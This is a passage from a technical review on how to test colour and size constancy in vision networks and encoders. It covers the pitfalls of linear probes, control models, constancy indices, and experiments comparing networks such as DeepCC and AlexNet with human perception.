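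In a test of size constancy, a linear probe can also succeed by doing the computation that the test is meant to find in the model. At small visual angles, true width is proportional to image width times distance, so the logarithm of true width is the sum of the other two logarithms plus a constant. If a model's features contain the logarithms of image width and distance but the model never combines them, a linear probe can add them and recover the true width almost perfectly. Testing the probe at new distances won't reveal this, because the sum gives the correct width there too.

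Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the information a probe can read from a layer isn't always information the model uses there. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, then copied some of its features from one run into another (activation patching). For example, they copied the features at one shape's position from a run with two shapes into a run with one, to see whether the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single shape's position with over 90% accuracy, but copying those features had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying the features changed the answer. A tester who used only the probe would have picked the wrong layers. The study tested one small model on 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't establish how common this mismatch is.

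Another way to test whether the network uses some information is to alter a direction in its features. A direction is a weighted mix of features, such as the mix that a linear probe has learned to read. The tester can subtract that mix from the features, or strengthen it, and see whether the output changes as predicted. The size of the effect can depend on which features are removed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in a factual-verification task, removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's answers much more than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

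Altering a direction can still give a false positive. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether one object was above or below another. The model was right 59% of the time, barely better than guessing, but a probe could read the correct answer from its features 94% of the time. When they strengthened the corresponding direction, accuracy rose to 79%. This looks just like knowledge that the model had but failed to use.

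The researchers then replaced the picture with a grey rectangle. Altering the same direction still raised accuracy by 19 points, compared with 21 with the real picture. The model already tended to answer "above", and the change had strengthened that tendency. The altered direction affected the output, but almost none of the improvement depended on the picture. On left and right, by contrast, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the picture, so the model was using it there.

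Under the practical standard Lampinen and colleagues adopt, a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if researchers can reliably read the information from it and changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. The grey rectangle suggests that, for vision models, the standard should also require the effect to depend on what is in the picture.

### Choosing the controls

An untrained network with random weights shows how much of a result comes from the images and the network's layout. In parts of a monkey's visual system, a cell's response to two objects together is roughly the average of its responses to each alone. Jacob and colleagues found that their untrained network followed this rule perfectly. Its responses to any two natural images had a correlation of about 0.98, so it gave nearly the same response to two objects together as to each alone, and the average matched automatically.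 A network like that would also pass any constancy test that never changed the property being tested.

If an effect doesn't appear in an untrained network, training matters, but finding out which part of the training matters requires a control model trained without the variation in question. Stojnić and colleagues trained copies of one network on photographs whose compression settings correlated with the object's category to varying degrees. With no correlation, a probe could barely predict the settings better than chance. The probe improved as the correlation grew stronger, which is good evidence that the correlation in the training images causes the network's sensitivity to compression. Training such controls is expensive, and for the largest encoders few people outside the companies that made them could afford it.

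Some controls take little extra work. In case a blank picture was too strange, Liao and colleagues also tried a real one that didn't match the question, and got the same results. A tester can retrain a probe on shuffled labels. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares its chosen direction with 22 random ones. In that study, a probe with access to all the features was perfect at each of 32 layers, so it couldn't help decide where to intervene. If a test finds no constancy, it should also include a case where constancy certainly exists, to show that the method could have found it.

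### Fixing the score

The usual score is the constancy index:

constancy index = (R − S) / (C − S)

The index is (R − S) / (C − S), where R is the model's response, S is the value predicted from the image alone and C is the true value. Suppose the model has learned widths from boxes 20 cm away and the tester now shows a 4 cm box at 40 cm. Its image is as wide as that of a 2 cm box at 20 cm, so S is 2 cm and C is 4 cm. If the model's response is 3.2 cm, the index is (3.2 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.6.

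An average of 0.6 can come from different behaviours. In ten scenes, the model might answer 3.2 cm every time, correcting for distance but not enough. Or it might answer 4 cm in six scenes and 2 cm in the other four, which also averages 3.2 cm. An engineer could fix the steady error with a simple adjustment, but no single adjustment would help with the mixed answers, which would leave a robot's grip right in six scenes and wrong by half in four. Most networks give the same answer each time they receive the same image, so a mixture usually means that something about certain scenes makes the correction fail, and the tester should find out what it is.

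To tell these cases apart, the tester has to look at the individual matches as well as their average. Flachot and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each match against the logarithm of the light intensity. A steady partial correction gives a straight line on this plot, and both people and the network produced nearly straight lines. But the network's constancy, which averaged 0.79, was much weaker for the palest of the three reference patches.

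The index has other quirks that the tester should settle beforehand:

- Brunswik preferred to take logarithms of R, S and C, especially when S and C are far apart. The same answer of 3.2 cm then scores 0.68.
- Scores above 1 are possible and mean that the system has overcorrected. They are errors too, and in an average they can cancel out scores below 1.
- If S and C are close together, the index is very unstable. With S at 2 cm and C at 2.1 cm, an error of just 1 mm moves the score by a whole point.
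- A colour can differ from both S and C in more than one dimension, so colour researchers use versions based on distances between colours, as in *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*.

The score also depends on the task, as the colour matches did in Arend and Reeves's experiment. Holaday's ten observers scored 0.86 when they judged the cubes naturally and 0.39 when they tried to judge the size of the image. For a network, the wording of a question or the quantity a probe learns to predict has a similar effect, so a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the task was.

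The tester also needs a rule for choosing the layer. Jacob and colleagues counted a network as having a property only if its last layer showed it. One of their tests used the Thatcher effect, in which a face with its parts turned upside down looks grotesque upright but normal when the whole picture is inverted. VGG-16 showed the effect in some middle layers and a weak reverse effect in the last layer, so it failed under their rule but would have passed under a "best layer" rule. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

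The sign of an index also needs checking. Jacob and colleagues' index for relative size subtracts the distance for proportional changes from the distance for disproportional ones. *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) prints the formula with the subtraction reversed, so a network with a positive score under one formula would have a negative score under the other.

### When full invariance is the wrong target

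A test that rewards unchanged responses can reward a model for losing information it needs. Shepard and Metzler showed people two pictures of unfamiliar block figures and asked whether the pictures were of the same figure from different angles or of a figure and its mirror image. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues gave this task to several families of vision transformer in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025). They made 20,000 pairs of images for each version of the task, half of them mirrored, using block figures, strings of characters, and rendered fruit on a table. At every layer, they trained a small classifier to tell from the two images' features whether the pair was rotated or mirrored.

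A network whose features ignore both rotation and mirroring would get a perfect score on a test that only rotated the figures, but here it would do no better than guessing, because the features of both pictures would be identical in every pair. Features could in principle ignore rotation and keep handedness, since a left-hand glove is still a left-hand glove however someone turns it. Mason and colleagues' argument that complete rotation invariance is itself undesirable, because it discards the figure's orientation, is therefore a little too strong. But a network has to work out handedness from flat pictures, and it probably needs information about orientation at some stage to do that.

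The results mostly fit this view. A transformer trained only to name categories did worse than CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, perhaps because a category label stays the same when an object turns or flips. In most models the middle layers did best and the last layers did worse, so testing only the final features would have missed much of the information. When the block figures could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 model succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19. Difficulty also rose with the angle of rotation, as it does for people.

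The title of the study claims a bit more than this, since a classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs performed the final step. But the study found a sign of equivariance in a layer that supported the easier block task. As a figure turned through a full circle, its features in that layer formed a smooth loop that followed the angle.

*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) builds equivariance into the model. The model encodes two views of an object, rotates each view's features to the other's pose, and is trained to reconstruct the other view from them. After training, rotating the features produces a new view of the object. A test of this model would therefore count it as a failure if the features stayed the same when the object turned.

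## Testing colour constancy

A colour test also has to detect features that never change, so it must vary the surfaces as well as the lights. Flachot and colleagues varied both in 2022, when they trained DeepCC, the small network described earlier, to name the surface colour of an object.

### A network trained to name surfaces

Flachot and colleagues made their images with a program that simulates how light of each wavelength bounces around a scene. Each image shows an object floating in a simple room, with a lamp on the ceiling and six coloured patches on the back wall. The object has one of 2,115 shapes and the surface colour of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples. The researchers rendered every chip under 279 natural lights, 43 of them standard daylights and 236 measured in forests. They then converted the resulting 446,400 images into the responses of the three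 kinds of human cone.

The walls and patches had the same surfaces in every image, so the network could learn what they looked like under each light. A person who walks into an unfamiliar room doesn't have this advantage.

As a control, the researchers trained a network of the same design, Deep65, on the same number of images, all under a single standard daylight called D65. They trained ten copies each of DeepCC and Deep65. With new shapes and new natural lights, DeepCC identified the exact chip 76% of the time, compared with about 0.06% for guessing.

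The main test used 330 of the chips and four new lights, all equally far from neutral. The yellow and blue lights lie along the range of natural daylight, and the red and green lights lie to either side of it. The score was a constancy index based on distances between colours:

constancy index = 1 − (distance from the chosen chip to the true chip) / (shift that the light causes in the true chip's colour)

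The distances are in CIELAB units, which roughly match how different two colours look to people. Neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 units apart, and people can barely see a difference of 2.3. Suppose a yellow light shifts the colour of a grey chip by 10 units. A network that ignored the light would choose a beige chip about 10 units from the grey one and score 0. Choosing the grey chip would score 1, and choosing a chip 14 units from it would score −0.4.

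Unlike the index for size, this one can't go above 1, because it measures only how large an error is, not its direction. A chip 2 units from the correct one scores 0.8 whether the network corrected too little for the light, corrected too much or made an unrelated mistake.

DeepCC's median index was 1, and it scored above 0.83 on three quarters of the images. Deep65 mostly scored below 0. The two networks have the same design, so DeepCC's constancy must come from its training with varied lights. *Colour Calibration of a Head Mounted Display for Colour Vision Research* reviews experiments in which people scored from 20% to 90%, lowest for flat patches and highest for realistic scenes.

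DeepCC did best under yellow light, with a mean index of 0.86, and worst under red light, with 0.64. People also seem to compensate better for changes between blue and yellow, the direction in which daylight varies most. Flachot and colleagues think more experience with such lights explains both results. That's plausible, but it would be more convincing if a network trained on lights that varied between red and green showed the opposite pattern.

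### Taking the cues away

To find out what DeepCC was using, the researchers changed the room and tested the network again without further training:

| Scene | Median index | Median error (colour units) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0 |
| No patches on the back wall | 0.62 | 3.3 |
| Patches coloured as they would be under D65 | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| Whole room under D65, object under the test light | −0.46 | 11.4 |

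The patches clearly helped, but DeepCC kept a fair amount of constancy without them. The third row shows a cue-conflict test, in which the patches indicate one light and the rest of the room indicates another. The index of 0.22 suggests that DeepCC used both cues.

In the last row, everything around the object suggests the wrong light. DeepCC's error of 11.4 units was almost the same as Deep65's error of 11.3 on the same images. A hypothetical observer who measured the object's colour perfectly but made no correction for the light would have an error of 9.4. So DeepCC's constancy depended on the surroundings, and any cues to the light in the object's own shading were not enough to outweigh them.

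This last result isn't really a failure of constancy. A grey object under yellow light, pasted into a room under white light, looks much like a beige object that is actually in the room, and Flachot and colleagues expect that people would misjudge its colour too. The later lightness study recommends this kind of condition, where success should be impossible.

The unfamiliarity of the changed room probably does not fully explain the lower scores. When the researchers hid one patch at a time, hiding the red one reduced accuracy by 9.9% on average, and hiding the white one reduced it by only 0.1%. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, hiding either patch should have had about the same effect.

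The ten copies of DeepCC also differed from each other, even though they had the same design and training images. Hiding the red patch reduced one copy's accuracy by 22% and another's by only 2.3%. A tester who had trained a single copy could have reached quite different conclusions about the patch's importance, depending on the copy.

### Grey-world, white-patch and von Kries corrections

A network's score is easier to judge when compared with a simple formula's. The usual formulas estimate the colour of the light and correct the whole image for it. The grey-world method uses the image's average colour as its estimate and assumes that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. The white-patch method uses the colour of the brightest pixel and assumes that this pixel shows a white surface. Both methods can fail badly. In a photograph of a lawn, for example, the grey-world method treats the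 green of the grass as the colour of the light.

The standard correction is named after Johannes von Kries and is a division for each kind of cone:

corrected response = response to the surface / response to the estimated light

If the light produces long-, middle- and short-wavelength responses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6, and an object produces 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the corrected responses are all 0.5, which is a neutral grey.

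On the normal test images, grey-world with a von Kries correction had a median index of 0.48 and a median error of 4.6 units. White-patch did worse because a pale object close to the camera was often the brightest thing in the picture. Even when given the lamp's exact colour, the von Kries correction reached an index of only 0.65, with an error of 2.9 units. A single correction for the whole image can't account for local differences, such as light bouncing off a coloured wall onto the object. Flachot and colleagues conclude that DeepCC learned something better than a global correction.

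This comparison favours DeepCC somewhat. The network chooses from a list of chips, so an estimate that is nearly right can be scored as an error of exactly 0. The von Kries method can output any colour, so its small errors are counted. Its typical error of 2.9 units is less than half the distance between neighbouring chips, so rounding its output to the nearest chip would often have made it exactly right too.

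Many networks built for photography also estimate only the colour of the light. In *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether brightness affects six of these networks. They rendered 20 scenes in five colours of light with the lamp in eight positions, trained each network on half of the positions and tested it on the other half. Both halves had the same colours of light, but the errors were 275% to 725% higher on the test images.

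Those percentages make the errors sound larger than they are, because the networks' average errors on their training images were very small. They were 0.12 to 0.79 degrees (the angle between the true and estimated colours), and rose to between 0.81 and 2.96 degrees on the test images. Brightness itself may not be responsible for the rise, since networks usually do better on images they trained on, and moving a lamp also moves the shadows. To show that it was, Xie and colleagues would need to compare these results with errors on images that were new in some other small way, such as a slightly shifted camera. Still, anyone testing colour constancy should vary brightness separately from colour, in case a network confuses the two.

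### Similar scores with different internal codes

Flachot and colleagues trained four other networks on the same task: MobileNet, VGG-11, ResNet-50 and a small one of their own called ResCC. All four also had a median index of 1 in normal scenes. Unlike DeepCC, they still had a median of 1 when the patches were missing or wrongly coloured, but their medians also fell below 0 when the whole background was wrong. DeepCC therefore relied on the patches more than the other four did, even though all five had the same median in normal scenes.

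The networks also differed in how they represented colours internally. For each layer, the researchers measured the difference between the average responses to each pair of chips. They used these differences to place the chips on a three-dimensional map, then rotated the map to fit Munsell colour space, which is based on how similar the chips look to people. In DeepCC's fourth layer, the fit explained 91% of the variance. In the other networks, no layer got above 53%. The raw cone responses reached 66%, so on this measure the other networks' representations were less like Munsell space than their input was.

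The training objective doesn't directly explain DeepCC's human-like map, because it penalised choosing a neighbouring chip as much as choosing a distant one. The network's design seems to matter more, since an untrained copy of ResCC also fitted poorly.

This makes it hard to infer a representation from behaviour. DeepCC and ResCC would look nearly the same to someone who saw only their answers in normal scenes, and anyone who assumed that good colour constancy requires a human-like colour space would be wrong about ResCC. The maps are also incomplete. In ResCC's last layer, three dimensions captured only 54% of the differences between chips, so hue or lightness could still be easy to read from the dimensions left out. The maps show that the networks organise colours differently, but probes and interventions would be needed to find out whether they also contain or use different information.

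Probes on DeepCC's layers showed that constancy increased steadily from the first layer to the last, with no single stage at which the network corrected for the light.

### People and a network in the same scenes

Flachot and colleagues relied solely on other researchers' experiments to compare their networks with people. In *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) gave a network and people the same task in the same virtual scenes.

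Wearing a virtual reality headset, people first memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. Ten of them saw it in an office and ten in a landscape with grass, trees and a lake. The light then became red, green, blue or yellow, or stayed neutral. After a minute to adapt, they had to pick the original lizard out of five. If the new light is yellow, for example, the choices are:

- The reflectance match has the same grey surface as the original, so it now sends yellowish light to the eye. It counts as 100% constancy.
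- The tristimulus match sends the eye the same light as the original did under neutral light. To do that under a yellow light, its surface has to be bluish. It counts as 0%.
- Two more lizards are evenly spaced between these.
- The last lies beyond the reflectance match, so choosing it means overcorrecting.

The researchers combined each person's choices under each light into one best-matching colour. The index is calculated from that colour's position relative to the tristimulus match and the reflectance match. Unlike DeepCC's index, it can exceed 100%.

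The network predicts the surface colour at every pixel. The researchers had already trained it on other rendered images. For this study, they froze its encoder and fine-tuned its decoder, which turns features back into a picture. They fine-tuned it to predict the true surface colours in the baseline scenes, where all the cues are present, so its nearly perfect baseline scores are weak evidence of how it would do in unfamiliar scenes. To obtain the network's "choice", the researchers averaged its predictions over each lizard and interpolated between the two lizards whose averages were closest to grey.

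The scenes with cues removed are more informative, because the network never trained on them. In one condition, the lizard sat on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under every light. In another, a bright object stayed neutral whatever the light, which misleads anything that works like the white-patch method. Two conditions interfered with the scene's average colour, the grey-world cue. The researchers either added floating spheres in colours opposite to the light or recoloured the objects already there. The table gives the change in the index from baseline, in percentage points:

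| Condition | People, office | Network, office | People, landscape | Network, landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf of constant colour | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Bright neutral object | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |
| Added spheres | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
| Recoloured objects | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |

People and the network both lost most of their constancy when the objects changed colour, and both lost a moderate amount with the leaf. They differed most on the spheres added to the landscape, which hardly affected people but lowered the network's score by 64 points. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because the network predicted nearly the same colour for several of the lizards in these scenes, so tiny differences decided which ones counted as closest to grey. The network had also never trained with the spheres, and their unfamiliarity may have contributed.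 Adding spheres that leave the average colour unchanged would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity alone.

The bright-object condition is probably the weakest of the four. The object was missing from many of the screenshots given to the network, and people may not have looked at it much either, so a small effect doesn't show that the brightest point is unimportant.

A second experiment, with 16 people and four leaf colours, found a clearer difference. Keeping the leaf's colour constant reduced people's constancy only when the light's hue was roughly opposite to the leaf's. With a purple leaf in the office, for example, their index fell by 26 points under yellow light and rose by 4 under blue light. The network lost about as much when the hues were similar (3.1 points in the office and 24.6 in the landscape) as when they were opposite (3.9 and 27.6). Heidari-Gorji and colleagues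 conclude that the network shows a clear effect of hue direction in the landscape, but a 3-point difference is too small to be a clear effect.

An earlier version of the paper, which Heidari-Gorji and colleagues posted in February 2026, breaks down the network's scores by light. In the landscape, with all the cues present and a purple leaf that changed colour naturally, the network scored 110% under blue light but only 33% under green light. The first experiment's baseline scenes had no leaf under the lizard, so even the small change of adding one may have disrupted the network's correction.

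The two versions also differ on the network's overall agreement with people, which is scored on a scale where 1 is the level at which people agree with each other. The score is 0.76 in the February version and 1.1 in the published one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the estimate of human agreement, which fell from 0.93 to 0.63. The network's raw agreement with people is divided by this estimate to give the score, and multiplying each score by its estimate gives a raw agreement of about 0.7 in both versions.

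In the office, the network's scores across conditions had a correlation of 0.79 with people's, but a simple formula based on colour differences at edges reached 0.77. The office results therefore give little reason to think that the network works more like human vision than the formula does. In the landscape, the network had a clear lead, with a correlation of 0.68 against the formula's 0.49.

### Encoders never trained for colour constancy

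Both networks learned from the true colours of surfaces. General-purpose encoders such as DINOv3 and CLIP did not, so any colour constancy they have would be a by-product of other training.

*CANDLE* (Jian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared features for ten pairs of images, each pair showing the same scene under coloured lamps and under even, ambient light. Compared patch by patch, DINOv3's features changed less than those of CLIP and an ordinary image classifier. *PI-Light* (2026) tested DINOv2 on a few images and found that the similarity of its last-layer features was 0.97 to 0.98 when only the lighting changed, and 0.90 when the lighting stayed the same but the picture was degraded.

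Jian and colleagues call DINOv3's features illumination-invariant, which seems fair for the scenes they tested. But neither comparison included a repainted object, so the results can't distinguish colour constancy from insensitivity to colour. They attribute the invariance to a training objective that encourages the encoder to ignore variation in appearance, which could also lead it to ignore a change of paint.

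A better test would start with a grey mug in a visible room under white light. The tester would then either make the light orange or paint the mug orange, choosing the paint so that the mug's pixels change by the same amount. An encoder with colour constancy should change its features for the mug more when the paint changes than when the light changes. One that follows pixel colour should change them about equally in both cases, and one that ignores colour should barely change them in either. The tester should compare only the patches that show the mug, because a new light also changes the rest of the picture.

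A probe that reads surface colour from the features would also work, but it can correctly label a banana yellow under blue light just by recognising the banana. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trains probes to read objects' usual colours from encoders including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and tests them on kinds of object that weren't in their training data. To keep probes from relying on object recognition, a constancy test should do the same and also include objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana.

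A network may not need labels for surface colour to learn colour constancy. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, Ernst, López and colleagues (2024) trained a network to produce similar features for successive views of the same object under changing lights. The features became largely invariant to the light. Most encoders get much less of this training, since few collections of photographs show the same thing under many lights. Flachot and colleagues add that cameras have presumably already corrected the colours of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard training set. An encoder trained on them may therefore have had little variation in lighting to correct for.

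### Does colour vision track reflectance at all?

All of these indices treat a perfect match to reflectance as the ideal. One objection is that even human colour vision may not track reflectance. A surface looks brown only when something around it is brighter, and the same light looks orange against a dark background. Perceived colour therefore depends on relations between parts of the image.

The ratio between the cone responses to two neighbouring surfaces might also be enough to explain constancy, because it stays nearly the same when the light changes. A visual system could respond to this ratio without working out the reflectance of either surface or the colour of the light. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues point out that people are often poor at judging the colour of the light even when they are good at judging surfaces, as one would expect if they relied on ratios.

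*Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (Goddard and Remician, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people use the proximal stimulus, here the colour reaching the eye. Participants searched up to 16 small scenes, each behind a coloured filter with a dragon in the middle. In one task they looked for a dragon with a certain surface colour, and in another for one that sent a certain colour to the eye. For all ten participants, each additional scene slowed the search for surface colour more than the search for colour at the eye. Goddard and Remician conclude that the colour reaching the eye can guide a search before people attend to an object, whereas perceiving its surface colour takes attention. They used filters because the two colours were impractical to separate with coloured lamps, so the results may not carry over fully to lighting.

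The best reply is that a system can track reflectance through ratios. If a surface reflects twice as much light as its neighbour under every lamp, that ratio carries information about their reflectances. People also don't rely only on the nearest ratio, or the leaf of constant colour would have reduced their performance by much more than 14 to 24 points. *Color constancy in real-world settings* reports nearly perfect constancy when people did a natural task with all the usual cues available. Even in Goddard and Remician's experiment, people who attended to one scene at a time were about 93% accurate at detecting large differences of either kind. The researchers also cite evidence that responses in parts of the visual brain, such as area V4, are shifted away from the colour of the light reaching the eye and towards the colour of the surface.

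## Testing size constancy

Size is simpler than colour in one way, because a ruler settles what the right answer is. But a response can match an object's true size without any correction for distance. A "size" response in a network could follow at least four things:

- Image size is how much of the picture the thing covers.
- Distance-corrected size is the size of this particular thing, worked out from its image size and its distance. Only a response that follows this shows size constancy.
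- Usual size, or familiar size, is how big things of this kind normally are. A system that recognises a car can assign it a height of 1.5 metres without estimating its distance.
- Apparent depth is how far away the thing seems to be. It often goes with true size, because photographers step back to fit large things into the picture.

Three changes can separate them. Suppose the baseline is a car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away, and the tester also has a perfect replica 15 cm high:

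| Picture | Image size | Distance-corrected size | Usual size | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m | half | same | same | double |
| Replica at 1 m | same | a tenth | same | a tenth |
| Replica at 10 m, beside the car | a tenth | a tenth | same | same |

The replica has to look like a real car. If it has plastic seams or oversized wheels, a network may treat toy cars as a separate kind of object with a usual size of 15 cm, and then usual size and distance-corrected size would change together. Shrinking a rendered car avoids this problem.

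To get metres from one picture, a system has to use the familiar size of something in it, or something equivalent such as the height of the camera. This is because image size depends only on the ratio of size to distance, so a street and a perfect miniature of it produce the same photograph, apart from blur. *Amodal Completion and Size Constancy in Natural Scenes* (2015) describes how an object's known size and image size give its distance, and how image sizes give the relative sizes of everything else once the relative distances are known.

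Size constancy depends on which cues a network uses to judge scale. If it judges a car's size only from the fact that it is a car, it will assign a replica that isn't life-size the size of a real car. It could get the replica's size right by using the doors and people around it for scale.

### A size axis in AlexNet

Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, looked for true size in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier that had learned 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million photographs. They gave it 100 pictures of single objects on blank backgrounds, ranging from a thumbtack to the Colosseum. They sorted the objects into eight size ranks, averaged the network's responses within each rank, and measured how similar the averages were. In their ideal ordering, similarity falls steadily as the ranks get farther apart:

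similarity = 1 − |difference in rank| / 8

In AlexNet's fourth layer, the similarities correlated at 0.96 with this ideal and at 0.94 with similarities based on the judgments of two people, who each compared all 4,950 pairs of objects.

Next, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the 50 directions along which the layer's responses to 50,000 photographs varied most. They removed these components one at a time, and only removing the second significantly weakened the size ordering. The logarithm of an object's size explained 48% of the variation in that component's value. The 0.96 makes the relationship look much tighter because it is based on averages of at least six objects per rank, which hide most of the differences between individual objects.

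Removing the second component also reduced the network's accuracy at naming photographs from 52.6% to 48.5%, so the network was using some information in that component. That information may not be size, because removing the component, which is the layer's second-largest source of variation, also removes everything else it carries. It would be useful to compare this drop in accuracy with the drop after removing a different component that accounts for about as much variation.

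To find out where the ordering came from, Huang and colleagues changed the training and the test pictures:

| Change | Correlation with the ideal ordering |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Training photographs without backgrounds | 0.96 |
| Training on 19 broad categories | 0.96 |
| Training on two categories, living things and artefacts | 0.95 |
| Training photographs repainted in random styles | 0.86 |
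| Test pictures reduced to silhouettes | 0.89 |
| Test pictures reduced to textures | 0.73 |

Changing the size of the objects in the images made no difference. An untrained AlexNet had no size component. Shuffling the test pictures, which destroys both shape and texture, removed the relation to size, so either shape or texture was enough. In human brain scans, the region that responds differently to large and small objects did so for silhouettes but not for textures.

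### What the size axis follows

The network's response stayed matched to an object's true size when its size in the image changed. This looks like size constancy, but the test pictures had blank backgrounds, so the network had almost no distance cues to use in correcting for image size. The pictures did show the object's shape and texture, which indicate what kind of thing it is and so how big such things usually are.

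The network may not even need to recognise the kind of object. Large artefacts might share certain corners or outlines that small ones lack, and a component could respond to these directly. Huang and colleagues tested one candidate, how spiky or stubby an object is, and found no relation to size. They did not identify which features of shape matter.

Their results for animals are another reason to be careful with the label. On a second set of pictures, the component did not reliably distinguish large animals from small ones (p = 0.08). A component that followed size in centimetres should distinguish a horse from a mouse. Huang and colleagues point out that the human brain shows the same pattern, which is interesting if the aim is to model the brain.

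These experiments support the claim that AlexNet has a component that varies with the usual size of familiar artefacts, and that removing it makes the network worse at naming things. They don't support the claim that AlexNet estimates the actual size of the object in front of the camera. Huang and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that cues such as shape are "unlikely" to distinguish toy cars from real ones.

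A toy replica of a car would make a good test. The tester could photograph the real car and the replica separately on the same driveway, each at 10 metres and at 20 metres, and read the component's value in all four pictures. If the component follows usual size, the four values should be about the same. If it follows distance-corrected size, its value should differ between the car and the replica but stay the same for each at both distances.

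Two problems could spoil this test. Huang and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole picture. In a real scene, that average would mostly measure the driveway, so the tester should average only over the area that shows the car. The replica is also tiny in the image at 10 metres, so the network may fail to recognise it. A third picture, with the replica at 1 metre, would help detect this failure because the replica would appear as large as the car does at 10 metres.

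No test of this kind seems to have been published for a network's features. Sun and colleagues include size experiments in their benchmark, but for models that answer in words. Fish have in effect passed a stricter version with discs, which have no usual size. Unfamiliar shapes would be just as useful for testing networks, because knowledge of ordinary objects wouldn't help them.

### Separating size from depth

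Huang and colleagues also did not control for apparent depth in their pictures. If an apple and a basketball fill the same part of a picture, the basketball is both larger and farther away, so a response to size would look the same as a response to depth. *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines* (Lu and Golomb, 2024) raises this objection and tries to separate the two.

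Lu and Golomb used existing recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of ten people, who had seen each of 200 photographs 80 times. Each photograph showed a different kind of object in a natural setting. For every pair of photographs, and for every 10 milliseconds of the recording, they trained a classifier to tell which of the two the person was looking at. High accuracy meant the brain responded differently to the two photographs.

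They then compared these differences with differences in three measures:

- For true size, they used other people's ratings of how big each kind of object is.
- For image size, they measured the diagonal of the object in pixels.
- For depth, they divided the size rating by the image size.

Depth, image size and true size are related, so the researchers used partial correlations, which show how well each measure matches the brain's responses after allowing for the other two. The match peaked at about 87 milliseconds for depth, 138 for image size and 206 for true size.

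They ran the same comparison on two image networks, ResNet and CLIP, and on Word2Vec, a language model that received only the names of the objects:

| System | Image size | Depth | Rated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and CLIP, early layers | yes | yes | no |
| ResNet, late layer | weakly | no | yes |
| CLIP, late layer | no | weakly | yes |
| Word2Vec | no | no | yes |

An earlier conference version, *Object Real-World Size Representations in Human Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* (Lu and Golomb, 2023), also controlled for how similar the photographs were pixel by pixel. The late layers still matched the size ratings.

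This is better evidence than Huang and colleagues had that the networks' size response isn't just a response to depth. But it can't distinguish usual size from distance-corrected size, because the raters judged kinds of objects, not the ones in the photographs. An unusually small boat would get the same rating as any other boat. Word2Vec even matched the ratings (with a correlation of 0.19) without receiving any photographs. When Lu and Golomb cut the objects out of their backgrounds, which removed most cues to distance, the late layers of the image networks still matched the ratings, though less well. One would expect them to keep matching if they represent usual size.

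The depth measure, which Lu and Golomb acknowledge is only a proxy, also has a problem with its scale. Raters used a roughly logarithmic slider, and their average ratings ran from 100 for a grain of sand to 423 for a subway train. If Lu and Golomb divided the raw ratings, as their description suggests, a train that fills the picture counts as only about four times as far away as a grain of sand that fills it, when the true ratio would be in the tens of thousands. The measure would then depend mostly on image size, and the peak at 87 milliseconds might have little to do with distance. However, the early layers stopped matching the depth measure when the backgrounds were removed but still matched image size, so the measure does seem to capture something about the scene. Even so, the order of the three peaks is weak evidence about when the brain registers distance.

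### A design that depends on distance

Yeh, Gayet and colleagues (2025), in *The neural time course of size constancy in natural scenes*, come much closer to isolating distance-corrected size, though they tested only people. They placed objects with large or small images at near or far positions in photographs of outdoor scenes, and compared two pairs:

- In the similar pair, one object has a large image and is near, and the other has a small image and is far. Their true sizes would be fairly close.
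- In the dissimilar pair, one object has a large image and is far, and the other has a small image and is near. Their true sizes would be very different.

The difference in image size is the same in both pairs, so a response to image size alone should separate the members of each pair equally well. A response that takes distance into account should separate the members of the dissimilar pair better. Yeh and colleagues also degraded the objects to make them hard to recognise, which weakened the influence of the objects' usual size.

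Classifiers could distinguish large images from small ones starting about 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Distance began to affect their accuracy at 200 milliseconds when people were looking directly at the object, and at 280 milliseconds when it was off to the side. *The temporal features of size constancy in two- and three-dimensional stimuli* reports earlier effects, at about 80 milliseconds for real objects and 150 for flat ones. But Yeh and colleagues point out that people in earlier studies could see the distance cues before the object appeared, so they could start processing distance sooner.

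This design would transfer easily to an encoder. The tester would train a probe on objects against a blank background to tell large images from small ones, then check whether the probe separates the dissimilar pair better than the similar one. Far objects usually sit higher in a photograph, so the tester should also shift the scenes to keep the object in the same place, as Yeh and colleagues did in their second experiment.

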